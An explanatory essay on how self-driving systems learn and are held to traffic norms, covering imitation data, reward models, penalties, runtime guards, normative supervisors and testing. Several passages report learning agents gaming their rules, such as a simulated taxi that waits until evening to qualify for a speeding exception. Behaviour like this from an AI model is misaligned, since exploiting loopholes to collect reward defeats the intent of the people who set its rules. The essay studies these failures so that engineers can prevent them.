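Suppose the reward subtracts one amount for each metre of missing clearance and another for each second of delay. In one scene, waiting behind a cyclist would delay drivers by 75 seconds, and 80% of them pass with 0.7 metres too little clearance. In a second scene, waiting would take 20 seconds, and half of them pass that closely. The even split implies that the two options have equal rewards, so these drivers treat 0.7 metres of the cyclist's clearance as worth 20 seconds of their time. Combining this ratio with the first scene gives penalties of about 0.025 per second and 0.72 per metre. The second scene is needed because many pairs of values would fit the first alone.

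The result is the value that drivers put on someone else's safety, and a cyclist might put it much higher. The method also assumes that drivers did what they meant to do, but the recording looks the same whether a driver misjudged the gap or didn't care about it. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019), a simulator for recording people's choices in crash dilemmas, lists inverse reinforcement learning as its next step but presents no results from it.

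### What drivers do and what they ought to do

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) used a large set of recordings published by Waymo to measure how closely drivers in six US cities followed two rules. Just over half of drivers always kept a three-second gap to the vehicle ahead. Of those driving at 80% of the speed limit or faster, more than 60% kept to the limit. Serious breaches were rare, and almost nobody exceeded the limit by more than a third (the paper's text gives this figure as a quarter, but its formula gives a third).

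How well drivers comply depends on the standard. A driver with a conformity score of 0.75 on the gap rule keeps an average gap of 2.25 seconds, which is too short under the three-second American recommendation but long enough under the two-second British one. The recordings don't show which gap is right. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that automated cars need this knowledge of human behaviour to drive more flexibly, and that people accept slight rule-bending. People may accept briefly exceeding the speed limit on an empty road, but acceptance is a poor argument for close passes, because the people who accept them are mostly the drivers who make them.

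A developer could imitate only good drivers, but someone must first decide who they are.

### Was the rolling stop learned or programmed?

Rolling through a stop sign is the standard example of a bad habit that a car might learn from people, but Tesla's cars did it because Tesla programmed them to. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function called "rolling stop", first released in October 2020, which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It worked only if someone had enabled it in the settings, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the function in a recall covering 53,822 cars. It knew of no collisions that the function had caused.

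Engineers set those conditions after deciding when breaking the law was safe enough. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas for faults that again included incomplete stops. Both recalls came before Tesla's switch to an end-to-end network, which Fortune (2025) dates to 2024, so neither is evidence of what that network learned by imitation.

The network made learned violations more likely. InsideEVs reported that in a demonstration of version 12, Elon Musk said the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs or giving cyclists clearance. Musk also said that fewer than 0.5% of drivers stop fully at stop signs, according to *Tesla's Unveiling of FSD V12*, a post on the blog of the vendor Tesery and not a strong source. If the figure is right, a network that copied the typical driver would roll through stop signs.

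Tesla therefore had to pick its examples. Greenspun (2023), quoting Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes staff who graded clips by looking for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Passengers rate Uber drivers, so this standard gives no direct weight to people outside the car, such as cyclists.

The closest thing to a documented learned violation involves signs banning turns on red or U-turns. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* reports that Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla workers who labelled driving clips. Some said they were told to ignore these signs, and Quartz explains that the system would then not learn to obey them. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality". If these accounts are accurate, the system learned to disregard the signs because managers let it. However, the accounts cover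 only the instructions workers received and do not establish how often cars then turned illegally.

Other evidence leaves the cause unclear. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a US investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's system, including running red lights. The investigation opened in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. A network might run a red light because drivers do, but it might equally have misread the signal. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026) reports that former labellers told Reuters they routinely saw the system speeding and that managers gave this low priority. Whatever caused the speeding, managers decided to leave it in place.

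Waymo's cars have also begun to drive more like humans, which the company says it intended. SFist (2025) reports that the cars began to roll forward before a pedestrian had completely left the crosswalk, and that Waymo confirmed its engineers were testing such behaviour. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports a Waymo director's explanation that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Bindley also repeats a resident's second-hand account of a Waymo rolling through a stop, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. Neither article establishes whether the new driving style came from training, written rules or both.

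The rolling stop was programmed, and the evidence that cars have learned unlawful habits from drivers is suggestive but incomplete. Whether a behavior was programmed or learned matters most for repairs. Tesla could switch off a named function in one release, but to remove a learned habit, engineers have to find the training examples that produced it, change them and retrain the network.

### Learning from pairwise judgments

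People can often recognise considerate driving even if they don't practise it. A developer can therefore show raters two manoeuvres and ask which is better. A reward model learns from their answers to score actions, and those scores then train the driving policy. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

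P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose 73% of raters prefer waiting behind the cyclist to squeezing past, and 88% prefer crossing the line with plenty of room to squeezing past. With squeezing past set at 0, waiting scores 1 and crossing scores 2. The model then predicts that 73% would prefer crossing to waiting, even though raters were never asked to compare those two options. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

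Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a high score doesn't mean that an action is acceptable. Raters who see only close passes will still prefer one of them. Training also pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring actions, including any that the model overrates because no rater saw anything like them.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to crash dilemmas. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. The system received 40 numbers describing each scene, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction, and had to choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

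The correct answers came from a written code. Under its utilitarian version, the correct action was the one that harmed the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Under a "Kantian" version, the correct action was always to stay on course. The system learned the Kantian version reliably, but since the answer never changed, this confirmed only that the training software worked.

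Mbrice and colleagues had two raters with no training in ethics compare pairs of outcomes and say which was more ethically appropriate. They used these judgments to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, which supplied 70% of the policy's reward, and fixed safety constraints supplied the rest. After two million training steps, the policy agreed with the utilitarian code in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). When they removed the human feedback and trained directly on the simulator's reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

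They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the policy faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it". This could be true of some people, but the study gives little reason to believe it because it does not report what the raters chose, or even how many pairs they judged. The raters' supposed preference is inferred from the trained policy's behaviour, which has simpler explanations.

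The policy did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, so it was wrong in the half where left was correct. That matches the "approximately 50%" of scenarios in which the paper reports self-sacrifice. If the test set had the same mix as the whole, about 20 of its 40 cases called for a left swerve, and the policy got 17 of the other 20 right. A policy with a general tendency toward self-sacrifice would probably not follow the code so closely in those other cases.

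The proposed biases do not explain the policy's behavior either. The paper cites people's reluctance to cause harm by acting, but that should discourage swerving in both directions, and the policy still swerved right. Self-sacrifice is an even weaker explanation, because the code counts only harm to pedestrians, so a car that endangered its passenger to spare them would usually be following the code.

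The unbalanced labels explain why the score looks so bad, but not why the policy avoided left. Always swerving left would have scored 50% across the 200 scenarios, better than the trained policy did on its test. If left had been correct in only a tenth of cases, a policy that never chose it could still have scored 90%.

The paper acknowledges that, with two raters, one person's habits could have shaped the reward model. But a collapsed policy, one that has stopped using an available action, is a likelier explanation for the missing left swerves. One of the paper's charts supports this explanation by showing that the learned reward levelled off while the true outcome kept getting worse. The caption attributes this to overfitting to "human preference noise", which is a training failure, although the discussion section denies that training failed.

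The comparison without human feedback suggests that the problem lies somewhere in the feedback process, but that process includes the reward model and its settings as well as the raters. The 90.3% is also the highest point on a training curve, while the 42.5% is a test result with a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 58%.

A better test would take little extra work. The researchers could publish the raters' choices and count how often they favoured self-sacrifice. They could also mirror every scenario, swapping left and right, and retrain the policy several times. If the policy still never swerved left, the raters' moral judgments would not be the reason.

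### Principles from ethicists' verdicts

GenEth, a program by Anderson and Anderson, learns from verdicts but produces rules that people can read. Sivill's *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (2019) explains that the program was built with input from ethicists and uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general if-then rules consistent with a set of examples.

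In an invented case, ethicists judge that waiting behind the cyclist is better than a close pass. Waiting scores 2 points better on protecting the cyclist and 1 point worse on delay. From this verdict, the program might generate the rule that an action is better whenever it protects the cyclist more. The ethicists then compare a wide pass with a ten-minute wait that protects the cyclist by only 1 more point, and they prefer the pass. This second verdict contradicts the rule, so the program narrows the rule to cases where the difference in protection is at least 2 points.

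If two verdicts contradict each other, no rule fits both, and the ethicists have to find out whether one of them made a mistake or the case descriptions left out something relevant. As with surveys, the rule can reflect only what is in the cases, so it leaves out the cyclist's fear unless someone included it.

### Language models that look up rules

Some recent systems keep norms as written text that a language model consults while driving. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions DriveReg, which retrieves traffic regulations, and KnowVal, which uses learned value preferences. The paper's own system, CPW-Drive, draws on Confucian ethics.

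In one study, researchers used a language model to extract keywords from 131 classical texts, then reduced these by hand to ten principles, including benevolence, moderation and propriety. For each of 135 simulated motorway scenes, a language model wrote down the relevant principles, some reasoning and an action, and an author with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy reviewed and corrected the result. While driving, the system finds the three stored scenes whose vehicle positions and speeds best match the current one. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads them and decides whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on.

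A run succeeded if the car completed 30 decisions without a collision. The table gives the percentage of successful runs as traffic became denser.

| System | Four lanes | Five lanes | Five lanes, densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPW-Drive | 93 | 86 | 72 |
| Same scenes, no principles | 85.5 | 77 | 67 |
| Traffic-safety rules instead | 88 | 72 | 44 |
| Cautious instructions instead | 93 | 76 | 55 |
| Best earlier system | 85 | 63.5 | 47 |

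CPW-Drive was somewhat slower than the earlier systems but much faster than the version with cautious instructions, so caution alone does not explain its advantage. Bi and colleagues credit the Confucian principles. Oddly, safety rules did worse than no principles in both five-lane settings. This suggests that the wording of the stored reasoning has a large effect, so it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from the Confucian ideas. In the densest traffic, the system scored only 5 points higher with the principles than without them.

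The test also measures collisions and speed, not whether the car treated people well, and the scenes were motorway traffic with no cyclists. A car that crashes in 28% of short runs is nowhere near ready for a road. The model's response time is another obstacle, because a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres for every second the model takes to answer.

Retrieval is more promising for traffic law, where the correct text exists and has exceptions that matter. For the cyclist, the system would need to retrieve both the ban on crossing a solid line and the exception for slow bicycles. If it retrieves only the ban, the car waits behind the cyclist unnecessarily. Even with both rules, the model may quote the exception correctly and then cross when an oncoming car is too close. To check whether the retrieved text determines how the car drives, engineers can delete the exception, rerun the scene and see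 whether the car still crosses.

### Checks on the data

Before training on recorded driving, a developer should measure how often the recorded drivers break the norms the car is supposed to follow. The method Bogdoll and colleagues used for gaps and speeds would also work for clearance from cyclists. The developer should count violations separately for each city and type of road, because a good average can hide one place where nearly everyone passes cyclists closely.

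It also matters who was driving. A company may screen its own test drivers, but it doesn't choose the customers whose cars record their driving. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* proposes adding the paths of other vehicles detected by the recording car's sensors. This yields far more examples, but nobody selected those drivers either. All these recordings show cyclists and pedestrians as people to drive around, without showing what they thought of how a car passed them.

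Judgments can fill that gap if the raters include them. Suppose 70 of 100 raters only drive and 30 also cycle, and that 80% of the drivers but only 10% of the cyclists prefer a close pass to waiting. In total, 59 raters prefer the close pass, so the reward model scores it 0.36 higher than waiting. The policy learns that the close pass is slightly better, although 90% of the cyclists, whom it would endanger, disagree. The score would be the same if all 100 raters were mildly unsure and 59 of them chose the close pass.

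The developer should therefore keep each rater's answers, along with how that person usually travels, and train separate scores for each group before combining any. Sivill tested a similar model, which estimates moral weights for each individual and their group. It predicted 82% of choices in a German driving simulator. In the original version, by Kim and colleagues, individual weights follow a bell curve around the group's average. Sivill questions whether people's morals are distributed that way. If drivers' and cyclists' views form two separate clusters, a single bell curve puts the average between them, where few people's views lie.

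Asking some raters the same question twice helps to separate disagreement from carelessness. If raters contradict themselves, the question is probably unclear and needs rewriting. If raters on each side repeat their answers, more data will not resolve the dispute, and the developer should take it to the regulator instead of adopting the majority's answer by default.

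## Keeping a learned driver within its norms

Each retraining can change how a driving policy treats cyclists, even if the developer only wanted smoother parking. Developers have four main ways to hold the policy to a norm from one release to the next. During training, they can subtract points for each breach or set a hard limit on breaches. They can also place a runtime guard between the policy and the controls, or add a normative supervisor, a program that works out which norms apply in a situation and removes the actions that break them.

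| Method | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing, though breaches become less attractive | A penalty that stays large compared with everything else the policy can earn |
| Hard limit in training | An average breach rate within the limit, if training succeeds | Training traffic that resembles real traffic |
| Runtime guard | No recognised breach reaches the controls while a permitted action exists | Correct perception and correct assumptions about how others move |
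| Normative supervisor | The same, for norms with exceptions and definitions | Correct facts about the scene and complete written norms |

### A penalty is a price

If a reinforcement learning policy loses 50 points for each breach and earns 2 for each minute saved, a breach increases its total reward whenever it saves more than 25 minutes. Following a cyclist at 15 km/h instead of driving at 40 km/h adds 2.5 minutes per kilometre, so the car would stay behind the cyclist for a solid line of up to 10 kilometres but cross a longer one illegally.

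A certain breach of the clearance norm must save 25 minutes to offset its penalty, but a possible breach needs to save much less. If a pass has a 1% chance of breaking the norm, its expected penalty is half a point, which saving 15 seconds offsets. The required time saving can also fall without anyone changing the penalty. If passengers complain about slow trips and the next release earns 4 points per minute saved instead of 2, the threshold for a certain breach drops from 25 minutes to 12.5.

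Many training algorithms also give less weight to points that come later. With a discount of 1% per step, a breach 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its penalty, or about 18 points, so an immediate saving of just over nine minutes would outweigh it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, therefore recommends counting future breaches in full when training runs have a fixed end.

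*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate the crash rate below which a reward function gives driving a higher expected reward than staying parked. The method compares staying parked, completing a trip and crashing halfway. If these earn 0, 100 and −50 points on a 10-kilometre trip, staying parked has the same expected reward as a policy that crashes on two trips out of three, or once every 10 kilometres.

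Knox and colleagues were able to apply this test to nine published reward functions. Seven of them rewarded crashing halfway more than staying parked. Even under the strictest, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. These were research projects, one of them set in a racing game, so the figures don't describe current commercial systems. They show how far a penalty can be from what its designers would have wanted, and the calculation is easy enough to repeat for every release.

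If the penalty is enormous, a policy that still drives badly may learn to avoid it by not moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

Penalties suit norms where a trade-off is morally acceptable. A car may reasonably hold up a queue for ten seconds to give its passenger a smoother ride, but no amount of saved time should allow it to make a close pass.

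### Hard limits and the case where nothing is permitted

With a hard limit, the training algorithm maximises reward while keeping expected breaches within the limit, as in the risk-limited policy that Li and Okhrin trained. A common method raises the penalty for breaches while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below it. If a new release puts more weight on saving time, the algorithm raises the penalty to match, so the developer no longer has to guess the right penalty.

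Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a budget still permits rare catastrophic failures. A budget of one breach per 10,000 trips allows a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week to commit 50 breaches in that time. Training also rewards the policy for committing breaches where they save the most time, so they could affect the same cyclists on the same narrow road every morning.

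A stricter method gives the norm absolute priority, so the policy cannot accept an extra expected breach to save time. From the actions with the fewest expected breaches, it picks the one with the highest reward.

But sometimes every action breaks a norm. If a van pulls out while the car is over the solid line to pass the cyclist, the car will stay over the line for the next second or so whatever it does. A planner that may choose only lawful actions has nothing to choose, so the developer has to decide in advance what happens next. The research offers several answers:

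- **Use a default.** In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), a fixed default policy takes over when no action counts as safe. This is easy to test, but a default of "brake to a stop" could leave the car across the line, in the van's path.
- **Take the safest action.** *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) falls back on the action with the lowest probability of a violation. This works for one norm. With several, someone still has to rank them, as a rulebook does.
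- **Relax the limits slightly.** Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, let their robots exceed a limit when momentum leaves them no alternative, at a cost that grows with the square of the excess. This brings back a price, but the limits give way only as far as they have to.

In the case of the car and the van, the best of these options is to rank the norms and choose the least serious breach, because the car can then still finish the pass or drop back.

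### Runtime guards

One common design for a runtime guard, which Gadipudi and colleagues use to keep robots apart, relies on a margin *h* that is positive while the norm holds. The guard requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

so the margin may shrink only slowly as it approaches zero. For the cyclist, *h* could be the gap minus 1.5 metres. With α at 1 per second, the car may close the gap at 1 metre per second when it is 2.5 metres away, at 0.1 metres per second when it is 1.6 metres away, and not at all at 1.5. If the policy tries to move in faster, the guard substitutes the closest permitted action.

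Guards can also work with probabilities. The guard in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* blocks an action if its chance of a violation exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 5 in 100,000. If waiting is the safest action and has a risk of 1 in 100,000, the guard blocks any pass with a risk above 6 in 100,000. In fog, where even the safest action might have a risk of 50 in 100,000, it would allow a risk of 55 in 100,000. The car therefore always has a permitted action, but it may take more risk in scenes that are already dangerous. A fixed ceiling like the one in Geisslinger's planner prevents that added risk but sometimes permits no action.

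Oh and colleagues proved that a guard need not make the policy perform worse, contrary to what many engineers assume. Their perfect guard steps in only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of situations from which it can remain safe indefinitely. With such a guard, even an untrained policy stays safe, and a policy trained to perform as well as possible matches the best safe policy. In simulated robot tasks, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unguarded policies.

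The proof assumes that someone knows this set, that every training run starts inside it, and that the environment follows fixed rules. On a road, the set depends on how hard the car in front can brake and whether a child will run out from behind a van. Developers can train a network to approximate the perfect guard. *FAITH* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee then no longer applies to the deployed controller.

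Still, the logic of a guard made of written rules does not depend on the policy, so the developer can retrain the policy and keep the same guard. This is a great advantage for a fleet that gets new software many times a year.

Waymo has said that separate software can check its learned driver, but not which norms the software checks or how often it intervenes. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, so having a check does not ensure good behaviour. Mobileye has published its RSS formulas, which are precise enough to use as a check. Tesla describes norms that emerge from imitation, but its account does not make clear whether any written rule can override the network's output. A regulator could reasonably ask all three companies for a list of the norms that any such checks enforce, and how often they override the learned driver in each release.

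### Supervisors that reason about norms

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a normative supervisor that can determine whether an exception to a rule applies, which a guard that measures a gap cannot do. The supervisor turns the current scene into a list of facts, adds the written norms, and passes both to a theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from them. Neufeld's example is the rule that lets drivers turn right at a red light if it is safe. To apply it, the supervisor needs the ban on proceeding at red, the exception, and definitions such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe".

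The supervisor removes the forbidden actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. If every action is forbidden, it recommends the one that violates the least of the norm system. Neufeld also used the supervisor during training to decide when to penalise the policy. In a version of Pac-Man that forbids eating ghosts even though this earns points, the policy learned to comply regardless of the size of the penalty. Pac-Man has a small, fully visible world, so the result shows only that the method works in principle.

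Filtering one action at a time also fails to account for where each action leads. Alcaraz notes that a lawful action can make a later breach unavoidable. For example, a car may lawfully start to pass a cyclist just before the road narrows and then have no lawful way to finish.

### The taxi and its stakeholders

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, trains the policy to predict norm violations as well as rewards. The norms come from models of several stakeholders, and the system uses arguments and counterarguments from these models to determine whether a norm applies. In the main example, an autonomous taxi is forbidden to stop on the road. The taxi company's model includes an argument for an exception, because taxis need to pick people up. The police model includes a counterargument that the exception lapses if there is a parking space nearby. In that case, the ban applies, and a taxi that stops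 on the road receives a violation signal of −1.

The policy learns two scores for each action, one for expected reward and one for expected violations. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting, the speed limit is 50 km/h and a parking space is nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
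| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi discards the two actions with violations and drives on to the parking space at 50 km/h. If it instead used a single score with a penalty for violations, it would stop illegally for any penalty below 40 points.

Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid with two stakeholders and three norms. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor, the taxi committed no violations and earned 77 points out of a possible 79. The taxi also obeyed when a simulated human operator switched the speeding ban back on despite an exception. Resolving a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 conflicts between them took only 6 milliseconds.

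When Alcaraz set a tolerance of one expected violation, the policy took a forbidden shortcut across the pavement to increase its reward. A tolerance therefore lets the policy violate norms to some extent for more reward, which the strict ordering prevents.

In another version of the grid, the taxi was allowed to speed if it was running late, which the rules defined as carrying a passenger in the evening. When waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi waited for the evening so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A car on a British road might learn a worse form of it. Because the solid-line exception covers only slow cyclists, the car could follow a faster cyclist closely until they slowed down, and then pass them lawfully.

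Alcaraz's remedy tracks whether the policy itself brought about the exception. The most elaborate version chose the right behaviour in all six small test cases, while a policy that simply maximised reward did so in one. These results are promising, but Alcaraz offers no formal guarantee that the remedy removes norm avoidance, which written exceptions can easily encourage.

The developer can remove the stakeholder models from the car after training because they are no longer needed. Removing them keeps the company's reasoning private and saves computing time. But the models could also have caught mistakes on the road, so a real vehicle would still need a safeguard.

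### Enforcing social and ethical rules at runtime

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules while a robot operates. Each rule consists of a default duty followed by exceptions. A monitor converts sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". An executable model of the rules then determines the robot's duty, and another component turns that duty into tasks that override the robot's existing plan. The system can therefore initiate actions, whereas most guards only stop or correct them.

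The tests used nine rules for a care robot that helps diabetic patients with meals and exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and fed them in through a small wheeled robot in place of real perception. They got the correct duty every time. The process added 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. They also demonstrated one of the rules, without its time limits, on a real humanoid robot.

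The perfect score shows that the software applies its rules correctly when its information is correct. It does not show whether the robot can recognise that a patient is in pain, or whether the rules are good. Four experts reviewed the rules and prompted several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired.

The delay grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. De Sanctis and colleagues found that the rule model took about 15 milliseconds with an artificial rule set similar in size to a published set of 39 rules for a car. Censi and colleagues thought a car would need about 200 rules. At two clauses per rule, the same growth would bring the delay to around half a second, in which a car at 40 km/h travels almost 6 metres. A developer could reduce the delay by loading only the rules that apply to the current type of road.

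The system can safely change what a robot is doing only when the robot is in a stable state. This is a harder problem for cars than for care robots, which can usually pause. A car halfway past a cyclist may need several seconds to reach a stable state.

Neither of the 2026 systems has controlled a road vehicle. Alcaraz's taxi moves on a grid, and De Sanctis and colleagues used the car rules only to compare sizes. The systems are better evidence about how to organise norms than about how well a car would follow them.

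### Mistaken perception and excessive caution

A guard can make the wrong decision if its information is wrong. If the sensors place the cyclist half a metre further from the car than she is, the guard calculates a gap of 1.5 metres and approves a pass that actually leaves 1 metre, and the log records the pass as lawful. Errors in the other direction make the guard reject safe actions, a problem that *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* also recognises.

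Engineers cannot detect such an error from the guard's own log. They have to reconstruct the gap afterwards from all the sensor data, including frames recorded after the pass, and compare it with the figure the guard used. If the company trains perception and planning together, it should repeat this comparison for every release, because retraining can change the guard's inputs even when the guard itself has not changed. A near miss without an override is another warning sign. A separate sensor or a simpler detector for the guard would reduce the chance that one error affects both the guard and the policy.

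Another remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tests this on several robot policies. The table shows the results for a policy that learned by imitating 200 safe demonstrations.

| Guard | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Without the unfamiliarity check | 42% | 51% | 7% |
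| With the unfamiliarity check | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The guard without the check did worse than no guard. Adding the check cut failures by about two thirds, but the robot left more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished. The equivalent on a road is a car stuck behind a parked van, which a developer who counted only breaches would miss. Unfinished trips, delay per kilometre and braking for no visible reason belong in the same report as the breaches.

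Oscillation is another sign. Oh and colleagues describe "chattering", in which a policy that doesn't account for its guard keeps proposing the same unsafe action and the guard keeps correcting it. A car might repeatedly drift toward the centre line and jerk back, alarming both the cyclist and the passenger.

### A policy that leans on its guard

Training with a guard protects people and equipment, but it can also keep the policy from learning from its mistakes. Suppose the policy proposes to squeeze past the cyclist and the guard makes the car wait instead. If the training software credits the result to the original proposal, squeezing past appears harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on guards, noted that the finished policy could still make unsafe proposals and concluded that the guard would have to stay on after training.

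Gadipudi and colleagues trained simulated robots with a guard and a standard learning algorithm. When they switched off the guard, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

This matters even if the company never intends to switch the guard off, because when perception fails, the guard may approve anything, and the policy is then the only protection left. The clearest sign that a policy is relying more on the guard is an override rate that rises from one release to the next while the breach rate stays flat. Judged by breach rate alone, the new release looks as good as the old one. Running each release in simulation with the guard off shows the difference directly.

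One remedy is to penalise the policy whenever the guard has to change its action, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021). Gadipudi and colleagues instead trained the policy only on the actions the robots actually carried out. They also generated artificial near-collisions, ran the guard on each, and trained the policy to copy the guard's actions. With the guard off, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, while policies trained with an earlier method collided in up to 44%. Policies that received the whole scene still collided in up to 8% of episodes. The researchers also flew up to five small drones this way. Roads are far less predictable than a room of cooperating drones, but the training method would work just as well in a driving simulator.

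*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same guard on throughout training and operation, so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. For a car, it is sensible to keep the guard on in traffic but also require the policy to drive acceptably without it in simulation. The developer should also retrain or at least retest the policy whenever the guard changes. A policy adapted to a 1.5-metre limit may trigger constant corrections if the limit becomes 2 metres.

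### Forgetting after retraining

Norms are especially vulnerable to the kind of loss that Li and colleagues measured after retraining, because a fleet that follows a norm well records fewer mistakes to learn from. As a fleet gets better at passing cyclists, for example, its recent logs contain fewer close passes, so a policy retrained mainly on those logs gets less practice at correcting them. A guard makes the shortage worse by preventing near misses the policy could learn from.

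*FAITH* keeps old unsafe and borderline examples in the training data for its guard, partly to prevent this kind of forgetting. The method is not specific to driving, but it fits the result from Li and colleagues, whose planner forgot far less when they mixed in stored examples. A driving company should therefore keep records of its worst cyclist encounters for as long as the norm applies, even if they come from old sensors or from cities where the fleet no longer operates.

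Forgetting may first appear as a smaller margin. If the median gap to cyclists falls from 1.9 to 1.6 metres between releases, every pass may still satisfy a 1.5-metre norm, so a guard set at that distance would not intervene. The developer should compare the full distribution of gaps with the previous release's for each type of road, and find out which change in the training data caused the shift.

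## Testing norms in situations the vehicle has not met

Comparing gaps across releases shows how the car treats cyclists in situations the fleet has recorded. A norm also has to hold on roads and in traffic the fleet has not recorded, so the developer has to create new situations and judge what the car does in them. Judging the car's behavior is often harder than creating the situations, because people may not agree on what it should have done.

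### From a norm to a test

The developer starts with one norm, such as the four-second margin for crossing a solid line to pass a slow cyclist. The next step is to describe a scenario in which the norm applies. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of description, which go back to a research project called PEGASUS. For the cyclist, they could look like this:

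| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car catches up with a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line while another car approaches |
| Abstract | The same scene in a formal language, with relations such as "the cyclist is ahead of the car in the same lane" |
| Logical | Cyclist at 10–25 km/h, lane 3–4.5 m wide, oncoming car 50–400 m away |
| Concrete | Cyclist at 15 km/h, lane 3.5 m wide, oncoming car 200 m away |

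The developer can run only concrete scenarios, so they have to pick specific values from the ranges. Ten values for each of six quantities give a million combinations, and at 20 seconds per simulation, one computer would need 231 days to run them all. The most informative values lie on either side of the point where the required behaviour changes. With a four-second margin, the behaviour changes when an oncoming car is about 190 metres away, so the developer should test 180 and 200 metres, and cyclists at 15 and 17 km/h. If the car crosses the line in all of these scenes, it has learned to pass cyclists without learning when to wait.

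Simulation is cheap and endangers nobody. Test tracks add real tyres and sensors but use dummies in place of people, whereas tests on public roads involve real people. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined simulation with driving on real roads. At a national competition in China, 20 systems from research institutions drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic around them. An onboard monitor checked each car's path against traffic law in 15 scenarios. More than half of the systems failed to yield to someone with priority, such as an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian at a marked crossing, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. The researchers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the systems would break the law in ordinary traffic.

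In the last step, a test oracle judges whether the behaviour was right or wrong. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an oracle that returns "pass" or "fail" separately for each property, so a car can pass on collisions and fail on lane markings in the same run.

### Judging behaviour without an agreed answer

Someone testing how a car behaves behind a cyclist often has no known right answer to check it against, unlike someone testing a calculator. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. For *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), researchers asked experts about almost the same situation. Some experts distinguished between what the car would do and what it should do. Together, the experts gave 13 reasons for following or overtaking, ranging from safety and law to efficiency and passenger comfort.

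One response is to use formal rules as the oracle. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) expresses Chinese traffic law in a form of temporal logic and checks simulated drives against it. The law allows a vehicle that has crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow to continue, but does not specify how promptly it must move. Sun and colleagues set the limit at two time steps, so a car that hesitates for three fails because of their choice. They could express 57 of the 60 rules they examined but test only 24, partly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings.

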